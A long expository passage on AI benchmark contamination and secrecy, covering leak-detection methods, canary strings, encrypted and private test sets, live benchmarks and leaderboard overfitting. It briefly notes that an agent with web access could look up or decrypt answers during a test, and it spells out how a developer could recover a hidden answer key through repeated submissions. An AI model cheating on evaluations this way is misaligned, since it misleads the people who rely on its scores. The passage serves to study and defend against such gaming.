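In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better estimates of how much scores rise for models that can already solve some of the problems. They took half the questions from each of six benchmarks, including GPQA and the AIME mathematics exams, and had a stronger model write worked solutions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these solutions and a set of clean ones. It averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on the clean solutions alone. The same comparison showed a 7.4-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

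The researchers also contaminated four models that were already good at reasoning, as a last step in training, and their scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. But when the test questions appeared only during reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and no worked solutions to copy, the contaminated models did not clearly outscore the clean ones. That training was short, so a longer run might have had more effect.

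The contamination in these experiments was deliberate, and an accidental leak would often raise scores less. The results are still a useful guide to how much a developer could gain by cheating. Ten points is more than the gap between the first and fifth models on many leaderboards.

### Memorised questions against fresh ones

GSM1k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 2024, is the best-known attempt to measure contamination without access to the training data. Its problems were new but matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, so models' scores on the two sets could be compared. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of memorisation.

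This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) show how a clean model can help correct for a difference in difficulty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, until it had memorised 200 public questions from SciQ, a science quiz. They then tested it on those 200 questions and on 100 fresh ones that required the same ability.

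| Model | 200 public questions | 100 fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before fine-tuning | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after memorising | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.10 higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones, so the fresh questions were probably somewhat harder. After fine-tuning, the gap was 0.26. Apartsin and Aperstein attribute the 0.16 increase to memorisation. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.375 on the public questions and by 0.21 on the fresh ones, so more than half of the improvement on the public questions was not memorisation of particular answers.

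The subtraction assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for a weak model and a stronger one. GPT-4o mini's gap was only 0.035. If that is closer to the right correction for the fine-tuned model, memorisation accounts for about 0.22. With 100 fresh questions, the 0.16 estimate also has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.075, depending on how often the two versions of the model fail on the same questions.

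The tiny model beat GPT-4o mini by 15 points on the public questions but lost to it by 7 on the fresh ones.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a study in which GPT-4 did far worse on medium and hard competition problems released after its training data ended. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have widely interpreted such declines as a sign of contamination. But later problems may be harder, or cover topics that were new when they appeared. A better test would be to add a newer model whose training data covers both periods and check whether the older model's scores drop more.

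### Searching the training text

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test questions. The usual method looks for a run of words, often 13 long, that appears in both. According to Arena, the developers of GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 all used this kind of matching. It finds verbatim copies but misses reworded or translated questions. It can also flag harmless matches, such as two law questions that quote the same statute.

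Apartsin and Aperstein used the method on 400 model-written questions from their benchmark. They compared these with 491 items from five public datasets and found no shared 13-word runs among 110,784. This rules out verbatim copying from those items, but the questions may not be new in substance, because a model could reword a public question it has seen.

A second method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for training texts whose embeddings are close to that of a test question. This can catch paraphrases, but it needs a cut-off for what counts as a match. Two different questions about the acidity of the same solution may have closer embeddings than a question and its loose paraphrase, so a strict cut-off misses leaks and a lenient one removes legitimate chemistry texts from the training data.

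### Testing the model's probabilities

Outsiders usually have access to the model but not its training data. If they can see its token probabilities, they can check whether it predicts the test suspiciously well. The simplest detector uses the average loss on a question. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a text the model has never seen should contain at least a few words to which it assigns a low probability.

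Common phrases and easy questions also have low loss, so a low loss suggests leakage only when it is compared with the loss on comparable text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that the right threshold can change with the tokenizer, the model family and the comparison text. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that training a raw model to be an assistant can also erase the signal.

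Ordering tests need no separate comparison text. Published benchmarks list their questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than any other. The tester calculates the model's probability for the original order and for, say, 99 random ones. If the order is arbitrary and the model did not train on the file, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, so a first place is fairly strong evidence of contamination. But the test fails if the developer shuffled the questions, or if the training data included them separately, from different websites.

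Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, put examples from a dataset in the prompt and measure how the model's confidence changes. The examples usually raise confidence if the model was not trained on the dataset. If it was, they may lower confidence, perhaps because they disturb a memorised pattern. A rise in confidence does not rule out contamination, however.

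### Asking the model to fill in the gaps

Some tests for contamination need only ordinary access to a chatbot. One, TS-Guessing, hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. In the MMLU question about lanthanides, the tester could hide option B, which is about the number of neighbours the metals bind. Someone who knows chemistry could fill the gap with many plausible statements, so a word-for-word match with the original suggests that the model has seen the question.

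A model can sometimes guess a hidden option without having seen the question before. If the other three options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. Testers should therefore also hide options in new questions of the same format, to measure how often models guess correctly without having seen the question. A wrong guess is only weak evidence that a question was not in the training data, because a model can remember that the answer is D without remembering the wording of B. The method does not work on open-ended questions, which have no options to hide.

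In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reviewed faulty tests and also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI chose these three to exclude reasoning models and acknowledges that the three models probably differ in capability. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, original human fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer.

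After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from none to strong contamination. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash described the problem with a username-checking rule and produced the exact fix. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a login problem after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

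Gemini's example is the most convincing of these, because the prompt contained almost nothing about the task. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a function should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could work out much of the fix from that. The comment that Claude quoted was in the project's public code until the fix removed it, so Claude could have learned it without seeing the benchmark.

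Recall shows that a model has seen some of the material, but not that it used this knowledge during the test or would have failed without it. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks produced strong recall, so nobody else can estimate *c* from the audit. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are better evidence of an effect on scores. If the model solved all of them from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of its score.

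If a model fails to recall a benchmark task, that is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on it, since GPT-5 may need more than 15 turns to find the right prompt. The comparison with SWE-Bench Pro is more informative because OpenAI used the same procedure on both benchmarks. Strong cases of contamination were much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Running the procedure on tasks written after the models were trained would also show how often GPT-5 accidentally steers a model to the right answer.

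### Detecting contamination in reasoning models

Reasoning models are harder to check because they write long solutions, which may look nothing like the text they trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues tested how well ten detectors could tell the half of a benchmark they had leaked to their contaminated models from the half they had held back. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random unseen one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

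Several detectors worked fairly well on a model fine-tuned on leaked solutions. The best, LiRA, reached 89% on average, but it assumes access to data like that used in training. A detector based on average loss reached 75%. The researchers then briefly trained the model on clean questions with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and LiRA fell to 80% and the loss detector to 61%. With more of this training, the loss detector and similar ones approached 50%.

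The model still remembered the answers, because its score stayed about 7 points above that of the clean fine-tuned model. The loss detector's 14-point drop seems to be caused by clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much any one update can change the model. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that clipping mostly discards unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. The model then becomes more confident in its typical answers to those questions, and those answers start to look like memorised ones. When they removed clipping, the detector's performance fell by only 2 points, which supports this explanation.

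Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. Almost every detector performed close to chance, even though the models' scores had risen by up to 12 points. The models had become more confident on both the leaked half of the questions and the similar but unseen half, so the detectors could barely distinguish them.

An AUROC of 61% is too low to tell whether a single question leaked, but it can still help show whether a whole benchmark did. With 99 leaked and 99 unseen questions, as in GPQA Diamond, a detector that guessed at random would average 50%, with a standard error of about 4 points, so a result of 61% is unlikely to be chance. But the tester needs a set of similar questions that the model has certainly not seen, and most public benchmarks have none.

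*The Illusion of Reasoning* (May 2026) proposes detecting memorised questions by making a model answer without any reasoning. A model can often still answer a question it has memorised, but will usually fail one it needs to work out. The tester compares the result with the model's performance on reference questions, which must be equally hard. The paper also criticises detectors that rely on memorised answers varying little between attempts, because reinforcement learning rewards varied reasoning.

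*LaRA* (2026) tests whether a question leaked into training by rewording it slightly and measuring how activity in each layer of the model changes. It improves on earlier detectors for models trained with reinforcement learning, but it still misclassifies some leaked and clean questions. It also requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers cannot use it on commercial models available only through a provider's interface.

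## Publishing the test in full

If the designer of the chemistry test publishes all 400 questions with the answer key, readers can judge what it measures and look for mistakes. Reviewers could find the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. Publication also lets outsiders rerun a test and compare their results with the original ones. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* documents an independent implementation of LiveBench, a test of mathematics, coding, language and other skills. On questions from June 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 33.2%, close to the 34.05% in LiveBench's own records, but on the August questions GPT-4o mini scored 17.9% in mathematics, against 39.29% in the records. Inspect Evals found no obvious fault in the scoring and noted that the sample of 232 questions was small. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points on that many questions,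 so the two setups probably differ in some way.

The drawback is that developers can train on the same files, by accident or on purpose.

### Canary strings, encryption and withheld answers

A canary string is a long random code that a designer puts in every file of a benchmark. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop every document that contains it. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, describes how designers can also use the code to try to identify which developers trained on the files, for example by checking whether a model can reproduce it.

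Filtering is voluntary, and it fails when someone copies the questions to another website without the canary string. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. The string is too long to guess, so it must have been in their training data, but it may have come from a blog post about benchmarks rather than the test files.

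Google filters its training data by searching for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this is weaker than filtering on the strings, because it misses any benchmark that Google did not think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger, because it also catches pages that quote a question without the string. Each method catches leaks that the other misses, so developers should use both.

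*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, illustrates the first problem. The developers searched their training data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in any of 208 benchmarks, but they removed the matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. The filter therefore does not protect tests of these models on the other 190. The search found contamination in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, though such a search misses paraphrases and translations.

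In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) propose a measure that requires less work from developers. The designer puts the test in a password-protected archive and publishes the password beside it. A person can open the archive in seconds, but an automatic crawler collects only scrambled data. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files. The designer also adds a "no derivatives" licence, which forbids others to repost the questions in plain text.

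This method prevents accidental contamination but not cheating, and Jacovi and colleagues say they assume developers want clean tests. An agent that can browse the web and run code could also open the archive while taking the test. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) warns that encryption fails if the key leaks, but the warning applies only to owners who keep the key secret.

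Encryption cannot hide the questions from a company that runs the tested model on its own servers, because the harness has to send them in readable form. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to evaluate such a model unless its provider promises to exclude the questions from training.

Other designers publish the questions and withhold the answers, as the makers of the language-understanding test GLUE did. This prevents models from memorising the answer key. But a developer may find the questions online and have people or another model answer them, without realising that they belong to a test. The owner also has to score every submission, and researchers often avoid submitting. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets with such leaderboards and found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose makers had reported results on the public practice portion without submitting to the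 leaderboard.

### LiveCodeBench and LiveBench

Questions written after a model's training cutoff cannot have leaked into its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming. It collects problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its contest date. The tester scores a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not published a cutoff. To compare several models fairly, the tester should use problems newer than the latest of their cutoffs.

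Jain and colleagues found that several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their cutoff or release dates. Each two-month window had only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 7.9 points, and a drop in one window means little. It is more convincing that the drops match the dates across several models. systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* adds that the same models' scores were much steadier on AtCoder. This suggests that LeetCode problems leaked into the training data, although LeetCode's contests may also have changed.

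*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) allows for rising difficulty by comparing such drops with those of control models, whose cutoffs come after the newest problem. Suppose that at an older model's cutoff date, its score drops from 60% to 42% and a control's drops from 75% to 65%. Difficulty then accounts for about 10 of the 18 points and leakage for the other 8. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points. It also assumes that the control has memorized old and new problems equally well, which is doubtful because solutions to older problems have had longer to spread online.

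LiveBench replaces its questions instead of filtering them by date. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 tasks built from sources such as recent mathematics contests, news articles, film synopses and public datasets. The plan was to replace a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test would be replaced in about six months. New questions would stay private for a month, and the oldest and easiest tasks would be replaced first.

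Replacing questions often is especially important when their source contains the answer. In one LiveBench task, the designers add spelling mistakes to the summary of a recent scientific paper and ask the model to restore the original. The original is online, so a model trained a few months later may have read the exact answer.

Neither benchmark has kept releasing public questions at this pace. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, and was still the latest on 10 July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. Researchers were still using it in September, for example in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. The release contains about 340 problems newer than the cutoff of a model trained on data up to September 2024, but none for models with cutoffs after April 2025. The benchmark has also become too easy. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists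 a top score of 90.52% and a fifth-place score of 88.65%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench* lists recent changes to LiveBench's software but gives 25 November 2024 as the date of the newest public questions. If the maintainers have added questions since then, outsiders cannot inspect them.

Later training cutoffs make it harder to renew a test by date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, found stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leave only a few months of usable problems. Some developers give separate dates for different training stages. Nemotron 3 Ultra's first stage used data up to September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026, so a tester who relied on the first date would include eight months of problems the model may have seen. The review found no stated cutoff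 for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) shows how few questions can remain when only recent ones are counted. It draws on 23,777 puzzles written by people, of which 254 date from May or June 2026. Only 56 of those are in the set used to test models, so a score near 50% on them has a standard error of 6.7 points. These puzzles are new for only six of the nine models tested.

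An agent with web access can also look up the answers to new problems during the test, since contestants often post their solutions soon after a programming contest.

### Generated questions

A program can produce new questions faster than people can write them. The simplest way is to use a template, such as "What mass of silver chloride forms when *V* litres of silver nitrate solution at *c* mol/L react with excess sodium chloride?" The answer in grams is 143.3 × *c* × *V*. With 0.050 litres at 0.10 mol/L, it is 0.72 g. LiveBench uses programs to generate some of its mathematics questions and its zebra puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who has which nationality, food or hobby.

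All the answers generated from a template depend on the same formula, so one mistake in it makes them all wrong. A template also adds less information than the number of questions suggests. If a designer produces 400 chemistry questions from 20 templates, and a model that can solve one version of a template can solve them all, the 400 answers carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is then 10.2 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 400 independent answers.

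Changing the numbers in a question stops a model from reusing a memorised answer, but not a memorised method. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe this as "new item, old template". They recommend that testers choose in advance changes that don't alter the ability being tested, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause. The tester then reports scores on the original and changed questions, with confidence intervals. If the gap between the scores is larger than chance would explain, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on familiar patterns.

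A model that has learned the method well may show no gap when the numbers change. To test its understanding of the silver chloride reaction, the designer could supply only 0.003 moles of sodium chloride with the same silver solution. The sodium chloride now runs out first, so the answer falls to 0.43 g. A model that applies the usual formula still answers 0.72 g. This version is harder, so the designer should compare the model's drop in score with that of other models or people.

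Language models can write more varied questions than templates can. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro summarises a chapter, constructs a solution of several steps that each use a concept from the chapter, and then writes a question that the solution answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, the correct option and the wrong options, and sends faulty questions back for repair. Checking a solution step by step is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which should make the answer keys more reliable.

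FLAME produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515, or about 28 cents each. Human checking took much more effort, with two experts spending 118 hours on 290 questions. In the random samples, they found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine-learning questions and none among 102 finance questions. The combined error rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval reaching about 4.3%, so it is probably lower than the 6.49% that earlier auditors found in MMLU. The machine-learning sample alone is too small to support that comparison.

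Islam and colleagues tested for contamination with TS-Guessing, which asks a model to supply a hidden wrong option. They used only questions with short options, numbers or mathematical expressions, and showed the model the question and the options that came before the hidden one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed far fewer of FLAME's hidden options than those of three older benchmarks. The models still guessed some of FLAME's, probably because the options followed a pattern. The older benchmarks may have more predictable options, so the difference does not prove that those benchmarks leaked.

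The test also cannot show whether a newly worded question poses a new problem. The models' training data may well include the textbooks, or other books that explain the same methods. FLAME removes the textbooks' exercises before it generates questions, which prevents direct copying, but it may still produce a standard exercise in different words.

Whether earlier exposure counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues consider it a problem only if it lets the model succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. If a test measures knowledge of corporate finance, a model can legitimately have learned the subject from a textbook, as a student would. Testing whether the model can reason about unfamiliar financial problems would require questions whose solutions do not follow the textbook's usual methods.

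### Datasets that models could answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but that developers cannot use for training. The idea relies on the keys and values that transformers, the design behind most language models, compute for every token in each layer. Each key and each value is a list of numbers, which the model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. When the model writes an answer, it reuses the stored keys and values, known as the cache, so it does not have to process the question again. Ordinary training, by contrast, requires the question's text, because the model learns to predict the tokens in it.

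Al-Lawati and colleagues would therefore release the following for each question:

$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\,V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_t^{(L-1)},\; Y\right)$$

*K* and *V* are the keys and values of the question's *t* tokens in all *L* layers. *h* is the last token's state just before the final layer, which the model also needs to start its answer. *Y* is the reference answer in plain text. The question is not published.

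The proposal has three requirements: nobody should be able to recover the question with reasonable effort, the model should answer as if it had read the text, and testers should be able to translate the cache for use with other models. Models already routinely generate text from a cache. For translation, the paper cites experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. But Al-Lawati and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they have not shown that a model gets the same score on a translated benchmark as on the original text.

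The first requirement may be the hardest to meet. Researchers have already reconstructed text from caches, although their attacks work less well on many newer models. Simply asking the model to repeat the question might be enough, because a model that can continue from the cache can also read further instructions. Developers could also keep the cache fixed and train a model to produce the published answer from it, which would teach the model the answer without revealing the question.

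The format would still prevent accidental training, because a crawler would find arrays of numbers instead of sentences, but a password-protected file would do the same in far less space. For Llama 2 7B, an older open model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 GB. If the 400 chemistry questions average 100 tokens each, their cache would take about 20 GB, or about 140 MB with the strongest compression that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite. The method also suits only tests with fixed questions, not conversations or tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next. And because readers could not see the questions, the test would lose the main advantage of publication.

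### Comparing scores after the questions change

Replacing questions makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. If LiveBench's maintainers replace a sixth of the questions, and a model's accuracy is 90% on the removed questions but 50% on the new ones, its overall score falls by 6.7 points even though the model has not changed. The maintainers can rerun older models on the new questions, but White and colleagues planned to keep no more than 50 models on the leaderboard, to limit the monthly work. The maintainers also cannot rerun models that companies have withdrawn.

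Suppose the designer replaces all 400 chemistry questions and a model's score falls from 70% to 64%. The difference between scores on two independent sets of 400 questions has a standard error of 3.3 points, so chance could explain the drop. If chance is not the cause, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have been familiar with the old ones.

To separate these two explanations, the designer can include the same 100 unpublished questions, called anchor items, in both versions. The anchors should cover the same mix of chemistry as the rest of the test. The first row below gives the average for models trained before the old questions came out, and the second gives the average for models trained before the new questions came out. For simplicity, we ignore chance for now.

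| | 100 anchors | 400 old questions | 400 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models at the first launch | 60% | 60% | not tested |
| Reference models at the renewal | 66% | not tested | 64% |
| The model in question | 66% | 70% | 64% |

The first group of reference models did equally well on the anchors and the old questions, so those two sets are equally hard. The second group scored 2 points lower on the new questions than on the anchors, so the new questions are about 2 points harder than the old ones. Difficulty therefore explains 2 points of the model's 6-point fall, and familiarity with the old questions explains the other 4. The model's anchor score supports this. It got 66% on the anchors, so it should have got about 66% on the old questions, but it got 70%.

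Subtracting percentages works when the scores are close together. If the later models were much stronger, a given difference in difficulty would change their scores by a different amount, so the designer should use item response theory to place both sets of questions on one difficulty scale.

100 anchors are too few to detect a 4-point effect, because a score of 66% on them has a standard error of 4.7 points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 560 anchors, more than either set of chemistry questions contains. The anchors must also stay out of training data. A model that had memorised them would seem more able than it is, and the designer would then underestimate its familiarity with the old questions.

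## Keeping the test hidden

Anchor questions, like any test that its owner wants to keep using for years, are useful only while developers cannot see them. How well an owner can hide a test depends mostly on where the tested model runs.

### Three grades of secrecy

The weakest protection is to withhold only the answers, which a developer can work out for itself.

An owner who also hides the questions still has to send them to most commercial models through the developer's programming interface (API), where the developer can log them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, an American college admissions exam, after which a student remembers few of the questions. A single run of the 400-question chemistry test can leave a complete copy on the developer's computers.

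The strongest protection is for the benchmark's owner to run the model on its own machines, cut off from the internet. NIST does something similar with face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST tests it on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. Anyone can run an open language model this way by downloading it. But companies guard the weights of their best models, and Trask, Messing and colleagues say in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unprotected weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

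### ARC-AGI's three sets

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that people find easier than AI systems do. In the first two versions, a model has to return a grid that solves the puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, the current version, consists of 135 interactive games in which the player has to discover the goal. Anyone can play 25 of them, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, sorts its tasks into three sets:

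| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and companies whose APIs receive the tasks | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | A few trusted parties | The prize competition |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". For the semi-private set, ARC Prize requires each provider to agree not to retain any data. It keeps web search off, because a model's queries could put the tasks on the web. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

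ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to detect leaks. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak would widen the gap. The gap also shrinks as scores approach 100%, even without a leak.

ARC Prize uses the same comparison to help decide whether to accept a new score from an outside submission. The two scores must be within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks too strict. If each set had 100 tasks and a system could solve half of all such tasks, the gap would have a standard error of 7.1 points and would exceed 3 points about two-thirds of the time by chance.

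Scores on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in May 2026. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September, using the standard harness, for $26,000. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, so the foundation seems to have made an exception or changed the rule. Models also improved greatly on other tests, so the rise is not evidence of a leak. The best check would be to run Astra on the private set, but sending those tasks to OpenAI's servers would make them semi-private.

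### What a score gives away

Even if the questions stay hidden, a developer can use the released scores to fit a model to the test. The simplest way is to submit several systems and report only the best. Suppose 20 systems would each answer 70% of all possible chemistry questions correctly. On a 400-question test, each system's score has a standard error of 2.3 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard errors, or about 4 points, above 70%.

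| Systems submitted | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points on the chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 |

Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their errors are usually correlated. If the correlation is *ρ*, the excess in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, the best score among 20 systems is about 2 points too high instead of 4.

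A developer can gain more by using each score to decide whether to keep a change. Suppose it makes 25 successive changes to a model, none of which improves the model's chemistry. Each change shifts the score on these 400 questions randomly, with a standard deviation of half a point, and the developer keeps only those that raise it. The average gain across all 25 changes, counting discarded ones as zero, is 0.2 points per change, so if the effects add up, the final score is about 5 points too high.

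If a four-option multiple-choice test has public questions and hidden answers, a developer can work out the whole answer key from exact scores. The developer submits A for every question, then changes one answer to B. If the score rises, B is right, and if it falls, A is right. If it stays the same, one more submission distinguishes C from D. For 400 questions, this takes at most about 800 submissions.

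Limiting developers to five submissions instead of 20 reduces the average excess only from 4.3 to 2.7 points. The owner can also round scores to the nearest 5 points, so that a developer usually cannot tell which of its half-point changes raised the score. But rounding also hides real improvements of 2 or 3 points, so the owner might instead announce a new score only when it exceeds the developer's previous best by more than chance would explain.

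The most reliable remedy is a final set of questions that the owner uses only once. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, gives entrants feedback during development but bases the final ranking on a hidden set, so overfitting to the feedback doesn't help an entrant on the final questions. The developer must choose one system before the final test, because the bias returns if the owner runs all 20 systems on the final set and reports only the best. Splitting the 400 chemistry questions in half to create a separate set also makes the final score less precise, raising its standard error from 2.3 to 3.2 points.

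ARC Prize tells developers that its tests are not a development tool, and it uses a single run rather than an average of several. It publishes results for unreleased models within 30 days of their release. This rule sets no deadline for a version the developer never releases, so a developer could in principle have several versions tested and release the best. Some companies have done this on Chatbot Arena.

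### How much to disclose

Truong and colleagues argue that owners should hide a benchmark's content but publish its design. The owner of the chemistry test would hide the questions and answer key, and publish the definition of chemistry, the grid of fields and skills, and the evidence that the scores reflect ability in chemistry.

Their case for secrecy draws on economic models of a game in which an owner sets the rules and a developer responds, not on a formal model or data of their own. In Braverman and Garg's model, the best balance between accuracy and the resources spent on gaming requires some randomness in scoring. A benchmark can provide similar randomness with a hidden test that draws new questions each time. A fixed hidden test does not, because resubmitting the same model gives much the same score.

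Another model, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, concerns hidden weights. Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a language model, and each week adds one point to its score on either recall or calculation. If recall counts for 80% of the overall score, ten weeks on recall add 8 points to it. Now suppose the benchmark's owner will toss a coin to decide which skill counts for 80%. Ten weeks on recall then add either 8 points or 2, while five weeks on each skill always add 5. Both plans add 5 points on average, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both skills.

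Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a decision rule can also make its decisions less accurate, especially when its designer does not know what people believe about it. A developer that wrongly guesses that the chemistry test is mostly organic chemistry, for example, might neglect the other fields. This risk supports the proposal to publish the design. In work by Bechavod and colleagues, people can learn about a hidden rule by pooling their results, and some groups learn more than others. Developers could also pool their results to learn about a fixed hidden test.

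Truong and colleagues also compare five existing tests. Stanford publishes nearly everything about its HELM benchmark, so the questions can leak. Scale AI hides the datasets behind its SEAL leaderboards and describes the tasks only in broad terms. The SAT comes closer to the ideal because its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

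The comparison illustrates the proposal but does not test it. Nobody has yet shown that benchmarks with this split give more accurate scores, and the few private benchmarks in the earlier study of saturation did not clearly last longer than public ones. The split between content and design also needs to change. Truong and colleagues count the rule for combining item scores as content, which they want to hide, but they also want owners to publish scoring criteria. It seems better to count the rule as design and publish it, because readers cannot interpret a score of 70% without knowing how the owner calculated it.

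### When the owner also sells training data

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", because the curator alone controls access, updates and scoring. That curator may also do business with the companies it ranks, a problem Bansal and Maini (2025) examine in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it also evaluates, and its listed customers included OpenAI and Cohere. This gives it an incentive to design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of such bias in Scale AI's SEAL rankings, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

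Bias can also arise when everyone acts in good faith. A company that sells training data may use similar prompts in its tests, which gives its clients' models practice that other models lack. It may also hire the same annotators to write training answers and to judge models. Those annotators may prefer models that have learned to write as they do.

Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' annotators. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. The two copies then responded to 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the better response to every prompt.

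| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

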